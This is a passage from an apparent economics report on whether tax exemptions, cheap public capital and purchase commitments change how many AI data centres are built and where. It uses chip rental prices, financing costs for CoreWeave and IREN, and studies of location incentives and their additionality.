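Few owners can finance a site on those prices, though, because customers pay them only for short commitments. Cape Fear Advisors compared what the companies disclose:

| Length of commitment | Yearly income per megawatt |
|---|---|
| Three to six months | About $40 million |
| Three years | More than $20 million |
| Five years or more | $9.7–18.7 million |

Length accounts for only part of the gap, because the contracts also differ in their dates, chips and customers, and companies measure megawatts differently. Still, an owner who wants five years of certain income has to give up a lot for it.

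The chip market showed signs of weakness by late 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply, although the Chinese report found that rents were broadly stable apart from one small drop. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, noted that chip rents had risen during the year while the price of AI tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, had plunged. Companies that rent chips are therefore paying more for them and earning less per token, which is hard to sustain unless each chip also produces many more tokens.

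### How much of the time are they in use?

There is little public evidence on what share of their chip hours data centres sell. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand chips were sold out in early 2026, so even an assumption that a commercial cloud in that market sold 80% of its hours would have been cautious. South Korea's low figures for its state-bought chips are not comparable, because they measure how heavily users ran the chips, and an owner with a fixed contract gets paid regardless of use.

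Such a contract moves the risk of idle chips to the customer, at least until the contract ends. Brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to sublet servers they no longer needed (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). Those start-ups now compete with the data-centre owners for new customers. A government that buys computing time in advance takes on the same risk, and it has no obvious way to sublet the time its researchers don't use.

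### What does borrowing cost?

The example's 6% interest rate is too low for 2026. Meta's Hyperion bonds paid about 6.6% in 2025. Newer companies pay more, and how much more depends heavily on their customers.

IREN, another company that rents out chips, pays about 7.1% on the debt for its Microsoft contract and 9% on debt for customers with weaker credit, according to Cape Fear Advisors. CoreWeave's rates vary more widely. Bonds it sold in June 2026 at a yield of 9.675% yielded about 15% by mid-October (EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026)). In late November, its bonds yielded 18%, while its banks were preparing a $4.5 billion loan at a lower rate of 7–7.5% because Meta's contract backed it (Faisal (2026), in *CoreWeave Lines Up a $4.5 Billion Meta-Backed Loan at 7%*).

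A strong customer is therefore worth much more than it was in the first calculation. Suppose a developer without one pays 15% on half its funding, and shareholders want 20% on the rest. The cost of capital is 17.5%, and the charge on the hypothetical site is $1.13 billion. If a contract lets the developer borrow 70% of its funding at 7.25%, the cost of capital falls to about 11% and the charge to $939 million, a saving of 17% compared with 5% in the first calculation.

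Modigliani and Miller's objection applies here too. CoreWeave says that loans backed by contracts can cover 70–100% of a project's cost, and each project's income repays its own loan first (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*). The holders of CoreWeave's ordinary bonds are left with most of the remaining risk, which is partly why they want 18%. The gap between 7% and 18% therefore overstates how much Meta's contract saves the company as a whole.

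The kind of contract also matters. Lenders accept customer contracts somewhat shorter than the loan. A five-year loan that CoreWeave took out in August is backed by contracts of about three years (Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). But a government that buys a fifth of a site's capacity gives a lender much less security than a customer that has ordered all the chips the loan pays for.

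Public support also becomes more valuable when private lenders lend less. Worldwide issuance of AI debt fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September, according to Financial Times figures quoted in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). A project that could have borrowed without a government purchase commitment in June might have needed one by September.

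### When public money decides a project

Public support changes whether a site is worth building only if the site would lose money without it and make money with it. Leaving running costs aside, the hypothetical site must earn $956 million a year to break even if it pays sales tax, and $909 million if it is exempt. If the owner expects to earn more than $956 million, the site is worth building without the exemption. If the owner expects less than $909 million, the exemption isn't enough. The exemption therefore affects the decision only for projects between those two figures, but the state pays for it on every project that goes ahead.

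IREN's contract with Microsoft shows that real projects can be that close to breaking even. Microsoft pays $9.7 million a year per megawatt. The data centre cost $14–16 million per megawatt and the servers $29 million, so the annual capital charge is about $9.4 million at a 10% cost of capital. That leaves $300,000, while electricity alone would cost close to $1 million on Epoch AI's assumptions. Cutting the cost of capital to 7%, the most generous form of state funding in the example, would lower the charge to $8.5 million and leave enough to pay for the electricity.

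Using the chips for one more year would have a slightly larger effect than the cheap capital. If they earned the same rent for a sixth year, the charge at 10% would fall to $8.4 million. IREN signed the contract without state funding, presumably because it expects the chips to be worth something after five years. Microsoft's prepayment of about a third of the chips' cost will also have helped.

A site that can rent out its chips for $40 million a megawatt doesn't need public money. If a site sells only half the hours it planned to, its cost per hour sold is twice what it expected, and none of these measures comes close to offsetting that increase. A subsidy also does little for an owner who lacks an export licence for the chips or a connection to the grid.

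A 5% saving matters more when a company has already decided to build and is only choosing between similar American states, because the saving can then determine which state it picks.

Public money makes the most difference to a project that lenders have turned down. A guarantee or a large purchase contract can get such a project built when no tax break would. But lenders usually turn a project down because they doubt that it will find customers or that those customers will pay, and if the lenders are right, the government bears the loss.

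## Would the data centres have been built anyway?

Additionality is the part of an investment that would not have happened without public support. If a government gives $100 million towards a $1 billion data centre that the owner would have built anyway, the additionality is zero, even if the data centre is useful.

A subsidy can increase total computing capacity, move capacity to a different place, or change who owns it. When a hyperscaler chooses Texas over Ohio because of a tax exemption, the exemption has worked for Texas, but the United States has no more computing capacity than it would have had without it. And if Nvidia is selling every chip it can make, the 13,100 chips that South Korea bought with its 2025 budget would otherwise have gone to other customers. In that case the purchase did not increase the world's supply, though it may still have achieved what the government wanted.

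Most of the evidence is about place, and people often quote it as if it were about the total. The argument that subsidies raise total private investment goes roughly like this:

1. The project lacks affordable capital.
2. The support is large enough to change the owner's decision.
3. It reaches projects at the margin, meaning those that would narrowly fail without it.
4. It does not merely push up the price of chips, power and other inputs.

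The first premise is not necessary, because a big enough tax break could change the plans of a company with plenty of cash. But in practice, a shortage of cash seems to matter a great deal.

### Who responds to a subsidy?

*Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (Zwick and Mahon, 2017) uses data on more than 120,000 companies to study earlier American rules that let companies deduct the cost of equipment sooner. Faster deduction is worth most on equipment that companies would otherwise write off slowly, so the paper compares industries that gained a lot from the rules with industries that gained little. Investment in eligible equipment rose by 10.4% relative to other investment between 2001 and 2004, and by 16.9% between 2008 and 2010.

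These effects are large, but small companies responded 95% more than big ones. Companies also responded only when the deduction brought in cash immediately rather than in later years. Tax Foundation's *Expensing Leads to More Investment and Higher Employment* notes that the top 5% of companies in the study made more than 60% of the new investment. An average that counts every company equally therefore overstates the effect on total spending.

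The results are an even weaker guide to data centres. Servers have a short tax life, so they gain less from the rule than most equipment. The earlier rules were also temporary, and companies presumably brought some purchases forward to qualify before they expired. The 2025 law is permanent, so companies don't have that reason to buy early.

Grants show a similar pattern. *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues, 2019) studied investment grants to British manufacturers. Governments direct such grants to struggling areas, so a simple comparison would make them look useless. The economists instead used changes in the EU rules on which areas could receive aid. These changes raised or lowered the maximum grant for reasons largely unrelated to how any one area was doing.

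A ten-percentage-point increase in the maximum grant raised manufacturing employment by 10%. All of the effect came from small firms, while large companies took the money without increasing their activity. *The Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, an earlier version of the paper, found no effect in firms with more than about 150 employees and no sign that supported areas had taken jobs from their neighbours, which is the usual worry about regional grants.

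For data centres, the owner's access to credit probably matters more than its number of employees. A developer with 100 employees and a long lease to Meta can borrow easily, while the bonds of CoreWeave, a much larger company, yielded 18% in late November 2026. On this evidence, subsidies should make the most difference to owners that lenders distrust and the least to the hyperscalers, which get most of the American tax relief.

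However, the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow fell by 70% in the year to September 2026. If small firms respond to subsidies because they are short of cash, the hyperscalers may respond more in 2027 than large companies did in these studies. But the hyperscalers can still borrow on good terms, so this argument is weak for them and much stronger for newer companies.

### Is the support large enough?

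The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* estimates that the faster deductions in the 2025 law cut the user cost of capital by 2.3% that year. User cost is what a company pays to own an asset for a year, including tax, and is close to the capital charge on the hypothetical site. Using mid-range estimates of how companies respond, the paper projects a 1.4% rise in investment.

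If the four hyperscalers responded in the same way, they would spend about $10 billion more a year, roughly what they already spend in five days. Big companies respond less than average, so the increase may be smaller.

These figures imply that a 1% cut in the yearly cost of an asset raises investment by about 0.6%. On the hypothetical site, an exemption from a 6% sales tax on chips cut the yearly cost by 5%. If every state offered the exemption, data-centre building would rise by about 3%. The states would give up tax worth 4.5% of the cost of every site, or about $1.50 for each extra dollar of building.

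The companies keep the tax that the government gives up, so the money isn't wasted from the country's point of view, but this is an expensive way to get more data centres.

Supporters of immediate deduction expect a larger effect. Tax Foundation modelled 15 hypothetical projects and found that the 2025 law raised their average yearly return by 0.88 percentage points. That could be enough to make a marginal project worth building. But faster deductions generally help projects with many long-lived assets the most, and most of a data centre's cost is for chips, which are short-lived.

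In *The most pro-growth component of tax reform*, Hartley calls new research "compelling evidence" that the policy is among the best available for growth. He wrote that research with Joshua Rauh and Kevin Hassett. Hassett directs the White House's National Economic Council, so he is not a neutral judge of the president's tax law. Even if the true response were three times the Congressional Research Service's figure, the hyperscalers would spend only about 4% more.

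A bill that Senator Mark Warner proposed in July 2026 would test this directly by denying the deduction to any property used in an AI data centre. The Tax Foundation warns that this may push AI investment overseas. On the hypothetical site, the deduction is worth about 2% of the purchase price, which could matter to a company choosing between two otherwise equal countries, but few sites abroad are equal because the company would also need power, a building and often an American export licence.

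### How much does an exemption attract?

Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute in Michigan, made the broadest review of American location incentives in *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development* (2018). He collected 34 estimates from 30 studies and concluded that typical incentives lead between 2% and 25% of the companies that receive them to choose the place that offers them. At least three-quarters would have made a similar decision without the incentive.

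Bartik thinks many of the underlying studies overestimate the effect. The Upjohn Institute's *How effective are local economic development incentives?* explains that he sorted the studies by their likely bias instead of averaging them. His range is still very wide, and few of the incentives studied were as large as a full sales-tax exemption for a data centre.

State evaluations of data-centre exemptions disagree far more. Virginia's legislative auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, estimated that the state's exemption caused up to 90% of the activity at the data centres that used it. Georgia's evaluators put their state's figure at 30%.

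The 90% estimate for Virginia comes from JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019). The auditor calculated it with a scale, also by Bartik, that converts the size of an incentive, as a percentage of a company's operating costs over 20 years, into the share of activity it is likely to cause. JLARC put the exemption at 21% of those costs, which is very large for an incentive. It did not observe what companies did with and without the exemption.

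That 21% is suspicious because Virginia's sales tax is at most 7%, and an exemption from it cannot be worth 21% of any total that includes the equipment. The operating costs must leave out most of the servers, which are the largest cost of a data centre. A 6% exemption on chips is worth only about 5% of the full yearly cost, which would presumably lead to a much lower figure on Bartik's scale.

JLARC was more careful with its number than some who later used it. It warned that the scale ignored other reasons for choosing a site, and that no one could verify executives' motives. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) concluded that the exemption "likely affects" decisions but that its exact importance is impossible to determine.

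Georgia's first evaluation, in 2022, used Virginia's 90% because it had too little data of its own. It estimated that the exemption would cost the state a net $56.7 million in 2030, according to the State of Georgia. The new evaluation puts the net cost that year at $780 million. Most of the increase must come from the building boom, because changing the 90% to 30% only reduces the extra revenue attributed to the exemption.

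The new evaluation, *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), uses records of 34 Georgia data centres that had used or applied for the exemption, and a commercial database covering all 50 states. Its fixed-effects model compares places with themselves over time, which removes lasting differences such as hurricane risk. The model also accounts for electricity prices, wages and the supply of workers.

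This method is better than Virginia's, but the 30% estimate is still rough. Justice and Shepherd estimated employment at each data centre from its floor space, so their measure of activity does not capture how much computing capacity a building holds. The model also cannot fully separate the effect of an exemption from growth that began for other reasons at about the same time. They considered other methods but found the data too limited.

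The two states' figures also describe different periods. When Virginia adopted its exemption in 2008, only six other states had one, so its offer stood out in the early years. By 2024, 34 states had an exemption and four more had no sales tax. In *Tax Expenditure Evaluation*, Justice and Shepherd (2025), from the same Georgia team, attributed 50% of data-centre construction in Minnesota to the state's exemption in 2013 but only 24% in 2024, as nearby states competed harder.

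A lower share makes each extra data centre more expensive, because the state also waives tax for those that would have come anyway. At Georgia's 4% state sales tax, the estimates imply the following costs:

| Estimate | Share due to the incentive | State tax given up per extra dollar of purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2019 | Up to 90% | At least 4 cents |
| Minnesota, 2013 | 50% | 8 cents |
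| Georgia, 2025 | 30% | 13 cents |
| Minnesota, 2024 | 24% | 17 cents |
| Bartik, typical incentives | 2–25% | 16 cents to $2 |

The dispute makes little difference to Georgia's budget. Even if no data centre in Georgia would have been built without the exemption, the state would have recovered only 29 cents of each dollar it gave up in fiscal 2025, instead of nine cents.

The answer matters much more for the wider economy. Justice and Shepherd estimate that each dollar of lost revenue brings Georgia $2.86 of economic activity, compared with $1.32 if the state had collected the dollar and spent it on services. On their figures, the exemption generates more activity than public spending would if it causes more than about 15% of data-centre activity. Their own estimate is double that threshold, but Bartik's range extends from well below the threshold to well above it. In Minnesota, the exemption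 generated less activity than public spending would have, at $0.98 per dollar compared with $1.19.

The Georgia result also depends on a model that assumes the state has spare workers and materials. If electricians leave other projects to build a data centre, Georgia loses some of the activity it would have had anyway.

There is some evidence that the local gains are real. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, used differences in American counties' exposure to the growth of data centres to separate the effect of the buildings from other local trends. They found lasting increases in employment and in the number of businesses. But their study and the research by Dany Bahar and Greg Wright behind Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* both measure the effect of a data centre on a county, not how many data centres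 a state's exemption attracted.

Every data-centre representative JLARC interviewed in 2019 said the exemption decided the choice between sites with similar costs. They had an interest in keeping it, but the claim is plausible for sites that are otherwise equal. JLARC also noted in 2024 that the only two leading American markets without an exemption, California and northern New Jersey, were small for places so close to Silicon Valley and New York. Expensive land and electricity could also explain much of that.

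So exemptions probably move data centres between states. Georgia's 30% is an estimate of what the exemption brings to Georgia while its neighbours also have exemptions. Many of those data centres would otherwise have gone to other states, so if all the states repealed their exemptions together, the country would lose a far smaller share of its data centres.

### When chips and power are scarce

If suppliers can't produce more, a subsidy gives buyers more money to bid for the same goods. Austan Goolsbee's 1998 paper, *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods*, tested this by comparing American equipment prices before and after changes in tax incentives. It found that a 10% investment tax credit raised equipment prices by 3.5–7% for several years, so suppliers captured roughly a third to two-thirds of the benefit.

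Prices rose most for equipment with long order backlogs, little competition from imports and many buyers who qualified for the incentive. AI chips fitted this description well for most of 2026. Nvidia had few serious rivals, the on-demand market was sold out early in the year, and most American buyers could use both a state exemption and the federal deduction.

If Goolsbee's figures apply to the hypothetical site, $63–126 million of its $180 million sales-tax exemption would go to Nvidia and its suppliers through higher chip prices. The owner would keep the rest, and its saving in yearly cost would fall from 5% to between 1.5% and 3%.

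A single state's exemption, such as Georgia's, has almost no effect on the world price of chips, so a company that builds there keeps nearly all of the saving. The price rises only because dozens of states and the federal government subsidise chip purchases at the same time. Likewise, South Korea can buy 10,000 chips at roughly the world price, but in a shortage its purchase leaves fewer for buyers elsewhere.

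Goolsbee studied ordinary equipment in an earlier period, so his percentages are only a rough guide to AI chips. Higher prices also encourage suppliers to expand, so after a few years some of the subsidy pays for extra chips. By late 2026 there were reports of unsold servers. If the shortage is ending, a subsidy will raise prices less and increase the number of chips sold more.

Electricity supply is harder to expand. JLARC's 2024 study found that, if unconstrained, demand for electricity in Virginia would double within ten years, mainly because of data centres. Building enough power plants and lines for even half of the projected demand would be difficult, and utilities may have to make new data centres wait.

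Suppose a region can connect 1,000 megawatts of data centres a year and companies have already applied for 2,000. A tax exemption that attracts another 500 megawatts of applications may change which companies get connected, but the region will still connect 1,000 megawatts a year. A loan that speeds up construction of a power line could increase that total.

Other customers may also pay for the shortage. Alvarez and colleagues found that data centres raised house prices and, after a delay, electricity prices. JLARC estimated that a typical household supplied by Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest utility, could pay an extra $14–37 a month by 2040, before inflation.

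Public borrowing can also crowd out private investment. The Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* (2025) estimates that the law's main permanent business provisions, including immediate deduction, would by themselves raise American investment by 1.5% in 2035. It estimates an increase of only 1% for the law as a whole, because larger deficits leave less money for private borrowers. A data centre could easily gain from the deduction while a housebuilder pays a higher interest rate because the government borrowed to fund it.

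### How large is the public money?

| Place | Public money committed or forgone | Public money only announced | Private money for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | More than $5 billion a year in sales tax in three states | None comparable | $720–740 billion planned by four hyperscalers worldwide in 2026 |
| EU gigafactories | €1 billion from the EU | Up to €9 billion more from the EU and member states | More than €20 billion expected |
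| South Korea | 3.5 trillion won for chips in 2025 and 2026; 116 billion won of equity | 3.85 trillion won for 2027 | 17 trillion won planned by Samsung at Haenam |
| Saudi Arabia | $3.3 billion from Aramco and Infra; PIF's share unknown | About $0.5 billion more from Infra | About $10.8 billion planned, little of it clearly binding |
| UAE | Not public | Part of the $30 billion Stargate UAE | $1.5 billion from Microsoft for shares in G42 |

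In the United States, the exemptions in Georgia, Virginia and Texas come to less than 1% of the hyperscalers' planned spending. If two-thirds of that spending went on American servers, the grant equivalent of the federal deduction would add about $15 billion, bringing the total to roughly 3% of planned spending.

Texas is an even clearer example, because companies had the same exemption there before and during the AI boom. AI made them want to build more, and the exemption cost the state more as a result.

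The EU has committed €1 billion, which Meta plans to spend in about three days. But that sum could matter a lot to a European consortium without a hyperscaler's income, and it equals 5% of the private investment that officials expect.

The South Korean government may end up paying for a larger share of the country's new computing capacity than the official plans indicate. It already has contracts and orders for about 32,000 chips, while the 210,000 that companies plan to buy are less certain. If many of those private plans fail, the state will have paid for a large part of the new capacity.

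In the Gulf, state money was probably essential to Humain and G42 as they exist now. It is less clear that the money added to the world's computing capacity, because OpenAI would presumably have used the chips for Stargate UAE at another site if Abu Dhabi had not offered to build one. The Gulf might also have had some data centres without state companies, since Amazon already ran sites in the UAE and Bahrain.

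A large share of a small market doesn't guarantee a large effect either. Economics Observatory's *How can past industrial policies help inform the new industrial strategy?* summarises a review by Britain's competition authority. The review found that industrial policies can raise regional employment and productivity, but the effects are small on average and very uncertain.

### What can the tenders tell us?

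South Korea's first two tenders drew no bids, so no company was willing to build that centre on the terms offered. Korean companies may still have had the money for data centres, since Samsung or Naver could reject the offer and build its own.

The third tender offered companies much better terms and attracted a bid, so those terms are probably why this centre is going ahead. But Samsung now plans to build far more at Haenam than the national centre. If it would have built there anyway, the state has mainly gained a share of the project and some influence over who uses it.

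The EU's extended deadlines are even harder to interpret, because they reflect slow national budgeting more than reluctance among companies. The early expressions of interest also don't show that the sites depend on public money, since a company that plans to build anyway has good reason to ask for a subsidy first.

This problem remains even if the tender succeeds. The companies best placed to win have already arranged land, power, customers and lenders, so they are also the most likely to build without help. EU State aid rules generally require companies to apply before they start work. This excludes projects already under way, but a company with firm plans can apply and wait for the result before building.

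Losing bidders could provide better evidence than winners of whether the data centres would have been built anyway. If six credible consortia bid for the three large sites, and two of the three losers still build at nearly the same size and on nearly the same schedule, the winners probably didn't need the public contracts either. If all three losers give up, the contracts probably made a real difference. Losing bids may be weaker, though, so the fairest comparison is between the lowest-scoring winner and the highest-scoring loser. The EU could make this comparison possible by publishing the scores and asking the losers two years later what they built.

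American states have created a similar test by accident. Arizona has suspended its exemption for three years and Ohio has closed its to new applicants, while most of their neighbours have kept theirs. If developers move their next projects to neighbouring states, the exemptions were affecting where they built. To find out whether exemptions also increase how much is built in total, researchers would have to check whether the projects that leave Ohio are built elsewhere.
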